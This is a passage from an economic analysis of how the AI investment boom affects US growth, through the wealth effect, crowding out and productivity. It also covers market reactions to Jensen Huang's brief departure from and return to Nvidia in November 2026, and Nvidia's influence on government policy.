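Furman put the displaced part at about half, but only "in very rough terms" and without showing a calculation. The main reason to expect a sizeable offset is that the Federal Reserve had plenty of room to cut interest rates if the economy had been weaker. Its policy rate stayed between 3.5% and 4.5% throughout 2025, whereas after the 2008 crisis it was already near zero.

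The answer also depends on whether one imagines that the boom never happened or that it suddenly stops. Without the boom, builders and lenders would have had three years to find other projects. If it stopped next month, the orders would disappear at once, while a new apartment block takes a year or more to plan. Saravelos's phrase about the "absence" of technology spending fits either case, but a sudden stop would be much worse.

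### The wealth effect

The wealth effect is the extra consumer spending that follows a rise in the value of households' assets. Knightley made the most explicit attempt to measure AI's part in it. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to mid-2026, households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion. He assumed that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, or about $500 billion of the $33 trillion rise. He spread this over the three and a half years to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP.

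This is right only if households spend the 1.5 cents once. Knightley derived his rate from a Federal Reserve note, Beach, Gamber and Moran's *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (2025), which fits this equation to US data:

(C − T) ÷ (Y − T) = α + β × W ÷ (Y − T)

C is consumer spending, Y is income after tax, T is government transfers such as Social Security, and W is household wealth. For 1964 to 2011, α is about 0.65 and β is 0.035, so an extra dollar of wealth goes with 3.5 cents of extra spending. The note doesn't specify the period over which this spending occurs, but there are two good reasons to read it as a year.

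Beach and colleagues describe their 3.5 cents as close to the 3.2 cents per year that Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek found in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021). The equation also makes sense only with yearly income. Household wealth in those decades was roughly six times yearly non-transfer income, so the equation puts spending at 0.65 + 0.035 × 6 = 0.86 times income, which is about what households actually spent. With quarterly income, wealth would be about 24 times income, and the equation would put spending at about one and a half times income.

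The $500 billion is therefore extra spending every year, for as long as the wealth lasts. By mid-2026 it equals about 1.5% of GDP, three and a half times Knightley's figure of 0.44%. It built up from nothing over three and a half years, so it adds a little over 0.4 percentage points to growth in each of them. So Knightley's figure is about right as a contribution to growth, although he presented it as the amount of extra spending. If wealth stopped rising, the extra spending would stay at about 1.5% of GDP but add nothing more to growth. If the gains disappeared, most of that spending would eventually go too.

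### How much of the wealth comes from AI

The $33 trillion includes gains that would have happened anyway. The accounting firm RSM puts households' shares and mutual funds at about $61 trillion in mid-2026. The S&P 500 had risen 90% since ChatGPT's release, so if households bought no more shares than they sold, these holdings were worth about $32 trillion at the start and gained $29 trillion, which is most of the rise.

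Share prices normally go up, and in November 2022 they were still about 15% below their January peak. A recovery to that peak plus ordinary growth of 7% a year would have raised prices by about 49%. The remaining 41 points of the actual rise are worth about $13 trillion. A September 2025 comparison by Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid gives nearly the same result. About 45% of that year's rise in the index came from giant companies outpacing the average one, and 45% of the $29 trillion gain is also about $13 trillion. Neither method isolates AI, because some of the giants' gains came from advertising and online shopping, while AI also raised the shares of smaller companies that make power equipment. Still, it is fair to attribute a little under half of the gain to AI.

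The share of extra wealth that households spend is at least as uncertain. Beach and colleagues find that the richest fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of an extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else 7.5 cents. According to RSM, the richest fifth own 87% of shares, which gives a weighted average of about 1.7 cents. Knightley's 1.5 cents is therefore reasonable for shares, although it would be too low for all wealth, which is spread more evenly. When Beach and colleagues estimate spending from share wealth directly, they get just over 1 cent per dollar, compared with 5 cents for housing.

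Other economists use higher rates. Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay puts the figure at about 3 cents in the bank's article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026). Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives 4 cents for shares and 2 for housing, which reverses the order of the two.

| Estimate | Cents per dollar of shares, per year | Extra spending from $13 trillion | Share of GDP | Points of growth a year |
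| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beach and colleagues, shares directly | just over 1 | $140 billion | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Beach and colleagues, weighted by who owns shares | 1.7 | $220 billion | 0.7% | 0.2 |
| McKay, in Horwich | 3 | $390 billion | 1.2% | 0.35 |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $415 billion | 1.3% | 0.35 |
| Oxford Economics | 4 | $520 billion | 1.6% | 0.45 |

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues have the best method for establishing cause. They find that when the national stock market rises, jobs and pay grow faster in parts of the United States with more share wealth, in businesses that serve local customers but not in those that sell to the whole country. This makes it unlikely that the link exists only because good economic news raised both share prices and spending. But share ownership may have become more concentrated since the years they studied, which would lower the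 rate of spending from share wealth. The most likely figure seems to be 0.2 to 0.35 points of growth a year. Some of the extra spending goes on imports, so the effect on GDP is slightly smaller.

### If shares stop rising

In 2025 alone, wealth may have mattered more. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a Banque de France analysis, Bigot and Espic (2026) model spending using income, transfers, credit, share prices, unemployment and the wealth of richer and poorer households. They estimate that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in consumption in 2025. Consumption is a little over two thirds of GDP, so wealth added about 0.7 points to GDP growth. If AI accounts for 45% of that, it added about 0.3 points, close to the middle of the table. But they fitted the model to data that stop in 2019, so the estimate depends on people still responding to wealth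 as they did before the pandemic.

Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) turns this into a forecast. Household wealth rose 5% in 2025 after inflation. If it stayed flat in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two thirds of a point lower. A fall of about 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to produce that outcome. The estimate was made three months before share prices fell in November. The calculation relies on Bigot and Espic's result, so it doesn't independently support that result.

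A larger fall in share prices would reduce household spending more. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that households would lose about $10 trillion if share prices dropped from 40 times earnings to 30, still slightly above their long-run average. Relative to the economy, that is about half of what households lost when house prices and then shares collapsed after 2006. If households cut spending by 1.7 to 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $170 billion to $320 billion a year, or 0.5% to 1% of GDP. Bivens assumes that households hold $40 trillion in shares. On RSM's newer figure, they would lose $15 trillion. If Beach and colleagues are right that people spend several times more out of each dollar of housing wealth than out of each dollar of shares, the fall in consumption would still be well under half of what followed 2006.

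Economists disagree about whether the United States has become more exposed to share prices. Beach and colleagues conclude that consumption now responds less to a given change in wealth, because the rich hold a larger share of wealth. Bigot and Espic conclude that consumption is increasingly sensitive to financial markets, because households hold more shares and share prices swing more. Both can be true, since a smaller response to each dollar can still produce a larger total effect when many more dollars are at stake. Filippo Pallotti, in *The US consumer still has some gas left in the tank*, a note for the bank Lombard Odier, argues that consumption growth has been fairly even across income groups, which should make it less vulnerable to a fall in the market.

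Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, uses wage data to argue the opposite. Total US wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, yet consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in BEA's first estimate for the third quarter. Baker, an economist who has long written about asset bubbles, thinks richer households are spending their share gains. Other households may instead be using up savings. Either would lower the saving rate, so the two look the same in the national accounts. The rate was 3.6% in September. In October, according to Brown, incomes rose 0.7%, but inflation-adjusted spending stalled and the saving rate went back up to 4.1%. One month proves little, but this support for the economy can stop quickly.

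### What the boom displaces

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending displaces another. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) explains that economists usually apply the idea to government deficits. If the government borrows more when nearly everyone has a job, it has to offer a higher interest rate, and some private investors drop out. Krugman argues that hyperscalers are now crowding out everyone else.

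The higher rates hurt other investors more than the hyperscalers because chips wear out or become outdated so fast. Suppose a house loses 2% of its value each year and a GPU loses 25%. At an interest rate of 6%, using $100 worth for a year costs about $8 for the house and $31 for the GPU. If the rate rises to 7%, both costs rise by $1, which is 12.5% for the house and about 3% for the GPU. Many hyperscalers could also pay for their chips from profits. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) shows the resulting split, with investment in information equipment and software still growing through the third quarter and the rest of business investment below its recent peak. As hyperscalers borrow more, they should become more sensitive to rates, perhaps dramatically.

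Housing appears to be the sector most clearly harmed. Wiseman reported that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, cites a 30-year mortgage rate of 7.32% and an estimate by J.P. Morgan's David Kelly that builders will start 1.32 million homes in 2026, the fewest since 2019. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, states flatly that data centres "squeezed out home building".

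AI borrowing may have kept mortgage rates from coming down, but it did not start the housing slump. Baker writes that mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point over the year, mostly in September and October. Housing investment had already fallen for five quarters in a row before most of that increase, and the only quarter in which it grew was the second quarter of 2026. Mortgage rates were already high because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, and Knightley adds that homes had become unaffordable after the pandemic. AI borrowing will probably hurt housing more from now on. Goldman Sachs expects housing investment to fall at a 5% rate in the fourth quarter.

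It is also unclear how much of the recent rise in interest rates AI has caused. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, which mortgage rates follow, rose about one percentage point over the year. Baker says the generally accepted view is that AI spending accounts for most of this rise, and Krugman agrees. Baker himself suspects yields rose because investors now expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. The two explanations overlap because AI spending is one reason the Federal Reserve might do so. Another is the war with Iran, which has raised energy prices and military spending.

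Baker thinks competition for workers and materials now matters more than interest rates. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they cannot find construction workers, and investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Deportations have made the shortage worse. Knightley finds that data centres and power generation are the only construction still growing. But he attributes part of the weakness elsewhere to the end of a subsidised wave of chip factory building, which should have freed some workers for other projects.

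The evidence on chips is stronger. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, after falling for decades before the boom. Horwich reports that Apple raised the price of its iPad Air by 25% in June and that Nintendo is raising the price of its Switch 2 console, both citing the cost of memory. Krugman says carmakers are suffering too. A company with a fixed budget for office computers can now buy fewer of them, in large part because of AI demand.

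Some investment outside AI is growing quickly. Lichtenberg's 2026 article reports that spending on industrial equipment grew at a 24.7% rate in the third quarter. That category includes electrical transmission gear, so data centres may have bought some of this equipment.

The best evidence that AI spending has displaced other investment across the economy is that total investment has hardly changed. Horwich shows private investment as a roughly constant share of US GDP since 2018, even though spending by the biggest data centre investors is heading for nearly a fifth of that investment. If AI had caused the whole decline in other investment, it would have added nothing to the total. That is an upper limit on displacement, because high interest rates and the end of the chip factory subsidies would have reduced other investment anyway.

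Krugman contrasts this with the 1990s, when technology investment soared and other investment rose too. He attributes most of the difference to foreign money, which financed much of the earlier boom and which he does not see surging now. Baker's trade figures complicate that argument. The US trade deficit was close to a record in the third quarter, largely because of chip imports, and a country that buys more than it sells abroad has to finance the difference with foreign money. Imports also limit the competition for American workers, since people in Taiwan and Mexico assemble most of the servers. The boom does need electricians, power and land in the United States, so displacement should be greatest there.

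### Does the boom fill a gap in demand?

The opposite view is that AI spending puts to use workers and money that would otherwise be idle. This is compatible with Krugman's argument, because crowding out applies only near full employment. When many people are out of work, extra spending raises sales and encourages other firms to invest, which economists call crowding in.

The AI boom may have displaced little other spending in 2025, because it arrived just as that spending was fading. Job creation had slowed, new tariffs were raising costs, and housing investment was already shrinking. The Federal Reserve was cutting rates by the autumn, which it probably would not have done if it thought the economy was short of workers.

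It fits the end of 2026 much less well. Consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, or 3.3% without food and energy, and in late October new claims for unemployment benefits were averaging 197,000 a week, the lowest since 1969. Kelly sees "a silver lining" in weak housing, because it keeps growth and inflation down during the AI boom. The labor market still has some slack, particularly among the young. Knightley cites an unemployment rate of 9.7% for recent graduates in July, against 2.7% for all graduates. But a recent economics graduate cannot do an electrician's job, so this slack does little to prevent crowding out.

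The Federal Reserve also limits the wealth effect. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20% rise in share prices increases total hours worked by at least 0.7% within two years, "unless countered by monetary policy". With inflation near 4%, policymakers have a strong reason to counter it. Goldman Sachs expected another quarter-point rate increase in December.

### Productivity so far

Growth in productivity, or output per hour worked, has recently looked very strong. The government first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the estimate to 4.9%, the fastest growth since 2020 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Baker had expected slightly over 2%.

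Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.4% over four quarters, a span that smooths out much of the noise. That is higher than the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which was based on the first estimate, and the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% in the twelve years before, but almost half of the period since 2019 was before ChatGPT.

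Little of the third-quarter jump in output per hour can be safely credited to people using AI at work. Output rose 4.9% while hours didn't change, but the output included a large increase in unsold goods. BEA's lower estimate of software prices also raised measured output. Nvidia's extra profit may also contribute, because any part that counts as US output raises national output per hour, even if no customer became more productive.

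Horwich found no productivity boom in data through early 2026. A San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines had been falling since 2024. Output per worker in information services, where AI spread early, was within its normal range. That sector is about 6% of GDP, so an extra five points of productivity growth there would add just 0.3 points to productivity growth across the economy. New technologies often lower measured productivity at first, because firms spend time on training and reorganising before they benefit. McKay noted that electricity and computers took decades to change how firms worked.

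Construction adds to growth only while it is increasing, so productivity matters to the claim about growth. Goldman's economists wrote in October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom". Something else will have to replace that impulse. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (January 2026) calculates that the services sold by new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment had added by that month, assuming that customers keep using the capacity at current rates and prices.

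Households won't provide much of the demand for AI soon. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month, or about $1 billion a year in total. US exports of computer services, a category much broader than AI, are about $22 billion a year. Most of the demand therefore has to come from American businesses, and their spending on AI adds to GDP only if it helps them produce more. In September 2025, Goldman estimated that gain at 0.4% of GDP over a few years, which is perhaps 0.1 points of growth a year. That is much less than AI investment has been adding, although AI systems have improved greatly since then.

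Workers have so far received little of the gain from higher productivity. Hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over the past year, and the share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. If productivity gains continue to go mainly to profits, consumer spending will depend more on the stock prices that reflect those profits.

### Would growth be weak without AI?

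The sizes below are percentage points of annual growth in recent years, and most are rough.

| Channel | Direction | Rough size | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI investment after imports | Raises growth | 0.2 to 0.6 | Moderate; the low end counts only spending above the pre-boom trend |
| Extra spending from AI share gains | Raises growth | 0.1 to 0.45 | High on direction, low on size |
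| Displacement through interest rates, workers, power and chip prices | Lowers growth | Perhaps half of the gains above | Low; rests on Furman's guess, and probably larger in 2026 than in 2025 |
| Productivity of businesses that use AI | Raises growth | Close to 0 so far, perhaps 0.1 soon | Low |
| Services from finished data centres | Raises growth later | Possibly as much as the investment | Low |

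US growth averaged about 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026. AI investment and the wealth effect together account for 0.3 to about 1 point of that. If nothing had replaced them, the economy would have grown between 1.3% and 2%. If other spending had made up half of the loss, growth would have been about 1.8% to 2.1%. Counting Nvidia's profit fully as US output could lower these estimates of growth without AI by up to half a point. Growth would then be quite weak on the lowest estimate, but none of the estimates is close to a recession.

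A sudden stop would be more dangerous. Suppose that within a year AI investment fell by a third and shares lost the $13 trillion attributed to AI. Investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centres is 2.5% of GDP, so the cut would be about 0.8% of GDP, or perhaps 0.3% after imports. If people spent 1.7 to 3.2 cents less for each dollar of wealth lost, consumer spending would fall by another 0.7% to 1.3% of GDP. Growth would also lose the 0.3 to 1 percentage point that rising investment and wealth now provide. Together, these effects would reduce growth from 2.3% to somewhere between 1% and slightly below zero, not counting any trouble among lenders or any help from lower interest rates.

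## What the November 2026 leadership crisis showed

Nvidia was without its chief executive for eleven days in November 2026, and US share prices fell sharply while he was away. They rebounded when he returned, which Coggan took as a sign of how much the market depends on one man. The episode is a rare test of the dependence claim, but it lasted only seven trading days, and investors had several other reasons to sell at the time.

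### How Huang left and came back

Jensen Huang had led Nvidia since co-founding it in 1993. He resigned after reports of relationships, including one with a customer's executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The suspicion is unproven, and Beijing denies it.

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. The company was badly prepared. Marketplace's *Jensen Huang is out* (2026) says that about 60 people had reported directly to Huang and that Nvidia had reportedly never made a succession plan. The board had no chair until that day, when it chose Harvey Jones.

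Nvidia reported its record $115.8 billion quarter on 17 November. On the results call, Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, and the company turned down Huang's offer to return. President Trump had been lobbying for him almost from the start. According to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026), Vice President JD Vance put the president's case to directors over the following weekend. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped persuade them, although Bessent had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before.

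The directors wanted to know whether Huang was a national security risk. Trump said officials gave them assurances, "at least with everything we know". The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and Nvidia announced the decision on 23 November. The board was still investigating whether a foreign spy had targeted him.

*'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them." He had written online that the country needed Huang to secure the prosperity of "not only the Company, but the American Economy", a plain statement of the dependence claim. When CNBC asked if the fall in the market had influenced him, he answered "Probably so", but said the long term mattered more. He also worried that a Chinese firm might hire Huang.

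Trump had a personal stake in the outcome because he held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says outside managers run his portfolio without his direction. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said such holdings raise the concern that a president will pursue policies that increase their value. Trump's intervention shows that the dependence claim is politically powerful, but his stake makes the intervention poor evidence that the claim is true.

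### Share prices on the main days

The table uses closing prices because prices swung widely during the day. Nvidia fell as much as 14% when trading opened on 12 November but closed down 4.3%. On 23 November, Gioino's morning article reported it up 34%, and it closed up 31.5%.

| Day | Event | Nvidia | Rivals | Firms Nvidia has invested in | S&P 500 | Nasdaq composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
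| 12 Nov | Huang resigns | −4.3% | AMD +5.9%, Broadcom +5.5% | Nebius −16.8%, after its own results | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| 20 Nov | AI shares slump | −14% | AMD and Broadcom among the hardest hit | Anthropic −9.1% | −3.7% | −5.3% |
| 23 Nov | Huang returns | +31.5% | AMD +6.9% | CoreWeave +22.3%, Intel +16.3% | +4.7% | +6.5% |
| 25 Nov | Credit rating warning | −3.9% | AMD −1.8% | Intel −0.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% |

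*Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, gives most of the figures for the first day. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) gives most of those for 20 November. *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (Associated Press, 2026) covers the day of the return, and *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports Nvidia's 14% fall.

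Nvidia's results did not stop the slide in stocks. The Nasdaq composite rose the next day, according to *Nasdaq Finds a Path Higher Ahead of Anthropic IPO* (Dittman, 2026), but the S&P 500 fell. On 19 November, both fell by 2% or more.

During trading on 20 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was 20% below its October high, the usual threshold for a bear market. It closed slightly less than 20% below that high, as Lange (2026) noted in *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*. Some accounts say the Nasdaq was down 20%, but that is true only of the Nasdaq 100 and only during the day. The S&P 500 closed that day more than 10% below its record.

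On the morning of 25 November, two days after Huang came back, the Nasdaq 100 was again down 20% from its peak. Its companies had lost more than $8.5 trillion of market value since the peak, and Nvidia accounted for about 23% of the index's fall, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's figures. The index recovered most of that morning's loss by the close, and the S&P 500 finished the week up 5.6%, its best week since April 2025. AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December and wiped out the market's gain for that week, Choe (2026) reported in *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*.

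### How much of the fall was about Huang

AI shares were falling well before the scandal. The S&P 500 and Nvidia both peaked on 6 October. On 22 October AI stocks caused the S&P 500's worst day since July (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026). On 5 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections and investors began to expect tighter rules on AI and data centres, the Nasdaq composite lost about 5% (Compton, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, 2026), nearly as much as on 20 November. By 25 November Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion of market value since its peak, but less than half of that loss came after the scandal broke (Bomey, *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*, 2026).

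Other bad news also came out while Huang was away. The yield on 10-year US government bonds had risen back above 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) adds two causes specific to chips, new US export curbs and the securities regulator's scrutiny of Nvidia's accounting. That scrutiny is connected to the scandal because it concerns sales through Singapore, but it would have hurt the shares whoever was running the company.

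The S&P 500 fell 9.3% between the close on 11 November, the day before Huang resigned, and the close on 20 November. Only 0.4 percentage points of the fall came on the day he left, and more than half came on 19 and 20 November. Four days after his return, the index was still 4.2% below its 11 November level. If his absence had caused the whole fall, his return should have reversed nearly all of it.

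The reaction of Nvidia's own shares is harder to interpret. They fell 4.3% when Huang left and rose 31.5% when he came back. If investors had simply thought the company was worth a fixed amount more with him, the two moves should have been about the same size. Surprise explains part of the difference. Reports about Huang had come out for days before he resigned, so many investors had already sold, whereas the board had ruled out his return less than a week before it happened. Some shareholders may also have been relieved at first that he had left. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Marketplace that Huang had become "too much of a distraction".

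Huang's return also brought news that had little to do with how well he runs a company. Trump said the government had no reason to think Huang was a security risk, which made further penalties less likely, and Trump had shown that he would step in to protect Nvidia. Two days later an investment manager, Chris Brigati, told Axios that "the Jensen Huang stock put is fading". A put is an option that pays out when a share price falls, so investors use the word for any backing that seems to limit how far prices can fall. Some of the 31.5% rise was also probably a rebound, since the shares had lost nearly 23% the week before. So 31.5% overstates what Huang himself is worth to Nvidia, and 4.3% probably understates it.

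Nvidia's own rise accounted for only about 1.6 of the 4.7 percentage points the S&P 500 gained on 23 November, when the company was worth a little over $3 trillion, or roughly 5% of the index. The rest came from other companies, including some far from chip design, such as the construction machinery maker Caterpillar, which rose 7.2%. On the New York Stock Exchange, more than four shares rose for each one that fell, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

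### What rivals' shares suggest

AMD and Broadcom would win orders and their shares would rise if customers trusted Nvidia less but wanted as many chips as before. If customers wanted fewer chips from any supplier, all three companies' shares would fall.

Investors traded on the first idea on 12 November. Jed Ellerbroek, a fund manager, explained it in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), saying that people would switch if AMD's or Google's chips became better and that "the demand for the chips is not going down". By 20 November, AMD and Broadcom were falling with Nvidia. Troise and Veiga traced the selling partly to worries that AI companies' heavy spending and high valuations were unjustified, which are worries about demand.

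When Huang returned, AMD rose 6.9%, even though a stronger Nvidia should hurt its sales. An index of semiconductor companies rose 14% that day. On the day he resigned, AMD beat the same index by more than six points. Investors seem to have seen AMD as a partial substitute for Nvidia, but their views on AI spending as a whole seem to have changed much more. The comparison is rough because the index includes Nvidia and two days are a tiny sample.

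The crisis was mostly about a possible fall in orders, not a shortage of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia kept selling chips throughout, so the two weeks provide almost no evidence of how its customers would cope if it stopped selling them.

### What did not move

Many people contrasted the fall in share prices with strong sales and growth figures. Bomey, for example, wrote in an article of 25 November that the economy was hot but stocks were not. However, most of those figures cover the months before Huang resigned.

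| Figure | Published | Period it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's sales of $115.8 billion | 17 November | August to 25 October |
| Nvidia's forecast of a gross margin between 71% and 72% | 17 November | November to January |
| US growth of 4.3%, revised up from 3.4% | 25 November | July to September |
| October prices and household incomes | 25 November | October |
| S&P Global's early survey of companies | 23 November | Mostly mid-November |
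| A weak jobs report | 4 December | Pay periods that include 12 November |

Neither the growth figure nor the weak jobs report can therefore show whether the crisis did harm. For the jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers about the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, which was the day Huang left.

The company survey is the only one of these that could have shown an early effect on business outside Nvidia. Its activity index fell from 55.9 to 54.6, a four-month low, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). A score above 50 means activity is growing, so companies were still expanding fairly quickly. The 1.3-point drop is small, and the elections, interest rates or oil prices could easily explain it.

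Nvidia's order figures have the same limitation. Its commitments to suppliers rose to $390 billion, a good sign that it expected strong demand, but it made most of them while Huang was still in charge. Nvidia issued its margin forecast after he left, but the fall in it reflects the cost of parts. The hyperscalers gave their latest spending forecasts in October and had no reason to revise them before their next results, around the end of January. Reports on the sell-off describe fears that customers would spend less, not customers cancelling orders. Oracle, whose shares had been falling with the rest, announced on 23 November that it had all the funding it needed to supply computing power to OpenAI under their deal, which suggests that investors had begun to doubt its funding.

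### The credit rating warning

On 25 November S&P Global warned that it might cut Nvidia's credit rating from AA, the third-highest grade. Bomey reports that S&P cited concerns about the independence of Nvidia's board and "key man" risk, meaning a company's dependence on one person. The warning came two days after Huang returned, so his return did not resolve these concerns for lenders. It may even have deepened the concern about the board, because the directors reversed their decision in less than a week under pressure from the president.

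A one-grade cut to Nvidia's credit rating would cost the company very little, because the rating would still be well within investment grade. The customers whose payments it guarantees have more to lose, since anything that weakens the guarantee raises the cost of building data centres. A one-grade cut would raise that cost only slightly, but a series of cuts during a slump would matter much more.

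### One person, one firm and investors' confidence

There is real evidence that Nvidia depends on Huang, but almost all of it comes from share prices. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager, told Reuters on the day Huang returned that investors' belief that he was "uniquely important to Nvidia and to the AI trade" was "being borne out". Share prices did show that investors believed this. But eleven days could not show whether Nvidia would design worse chips without him, because the chips it was selling in November had been in development for years.

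Gordon compared the resignation to Steve Jobs's departure from Apple in 1985. Apple's sales were several times larger ten years later, yet by 1997 the company was close to bankruptcy. Judging Jobs's importance by how Apple did in the first two weeks after he left, or even the first five years, would have given the wrong answer. Many founders leave without a disaster, so Nvidia would not necessarily follow the same path, but the damage from a founder's departure can take years to appear.

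Huang may matter more for his dealmaking and persuasion than for his engineering. Some analysts feared that a successor would slow Nvidia's dealmaking, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026), and CoreWeave, which relies on Nvidia's support, was one of the biggest gainers when he came back. In Marketplace's *Is Nvidia "too big to fail"?* (2026), the host Kai Ryssdal compared him to Steve Jobs as a salesman, but for a whole industry. If that is right, losing him could reduce demand for AI chips by making investors less willing to pay for them, even if Nvidia's engineers carried on as before.

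Some economists and analysts expected little lasting effect. At a technology conference in Lisbon on the day Huang resigned, one economist called his departure a "significant loss" for the industry, while another said that large corporations are built to outlast the people who run them (Euronews' *Nvidia without Huang 'a significant loss'* (2026)). Around the time Huang returned, Ajay Rajadhyaksha and Amrut Nashikkar of Barclays wrote that the risks facing AI should make the construction boom "slower and more selective rather than derail it". They pointed to strong company profits, and S&P 500 earnings per share were indeed on course to be nearly 33% higher than a year before. But those profits are from the summer, so they are evidence of the boom's strength before the crisis.

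The crisis showed how much investors' confidence in AI can change in a day, which can affect the economy through household spending. If households' $61 trillion of shares and mutual funds fell in line with the S&P 500 between 11 and 20 November, they lost about $5.7 trillion. At 1.7 to 3.2 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, a lasting loss of that size would reduce spending by roughly $100 billion to $180 billion a year, or 0.3% to 0.55% of GDP. That would slow growth noticeably but would not cause a recession on its own. Madhani and Rugaber report that some economists worried growth could slow if the market kept falling.

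By 27 November the loss had shrunk to about $2.6 trillion, which would lower spending by 0.13% to 0.25% of GDP if it lasted. People rarely change their spending because of a price drop that reverses within a week, so the effect of the November swings on their own was probably too small to detect in any data. A long fall in AI shares could still reduce spending noticeably, whether or not Huang stayed at Nvidia.

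## Nvidia's influence on government policy

According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to rehire Huang and assured the directors that, if they did, his administration would not punish the company for possible breaches of export controls or securities law. Trump may have promised this because he thinks the economy needs Nvidia. But he also knows Huang well, and some of his advisers already agreed with the company about selling chips abroad. Each explanation fits some parts of US chip policy better than others.

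### Lobbying, personal access and structural power

Lobbying is the paid work of persuading officials and legislators, often through trade associations, and US law requires companies to report what they spend on it. Personal access is an executive's ability to talk directly to a decision-maker, which costs little and leaves few records. Structural power is the influence a firm has, even without lobbying, because governments fear that acting against it would harm the economy.

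The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that in a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and governments that preside over high unemployment tend to lose office. Officials therefore look after business even without being lobbied. In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom added that companies can punish a government without coordinating. Each company that dislikes a new tax invests a little less, and voters blame the government.

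David Vogel argued in 1987 that the power of American business must vary, because it had lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety around 1970. Pepper Culpepper found in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that companies usually get their way on technical subjects that voters ignore, but lose much of their advantage once a subject becomes prominent. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) found that in the bank rescues of 2008, a bank's power over the government depended on how much it relied on its home country. HSBC earned most of its profit outside Britain, so it could refuse the British government's money and the conditions attached. The big US banks depended on American customers and regulators, so the Treasury could make even the healthy ones take part.

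Nvidia fits Lindblom's account only partly. It builds very little itself, and the hyperscalers decide whether to build new data centres, so they have most of the power he described. Nvidia's share of that power comes from the difficulty of replacing its chips and from its weight in the stock market. Like the US banks in 2008, Nvidia would also find it very hard to leave the US, because its engineers and largest customers are American.

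### Telling influence from agreement

A policy that Nvidia likes is weak evidence that Nvidia caused it, because an official who has always wanted American chips to spread around the world will approve exports whether or not Huang calls. Better evidence would be an official who reverses a position soon after hearing from the company, when nothing else important has changed. Other useful evidence would be Nvidia beating other powerful interests, or getting better treatment than AMD, which sells similar chips and has less access to officials.

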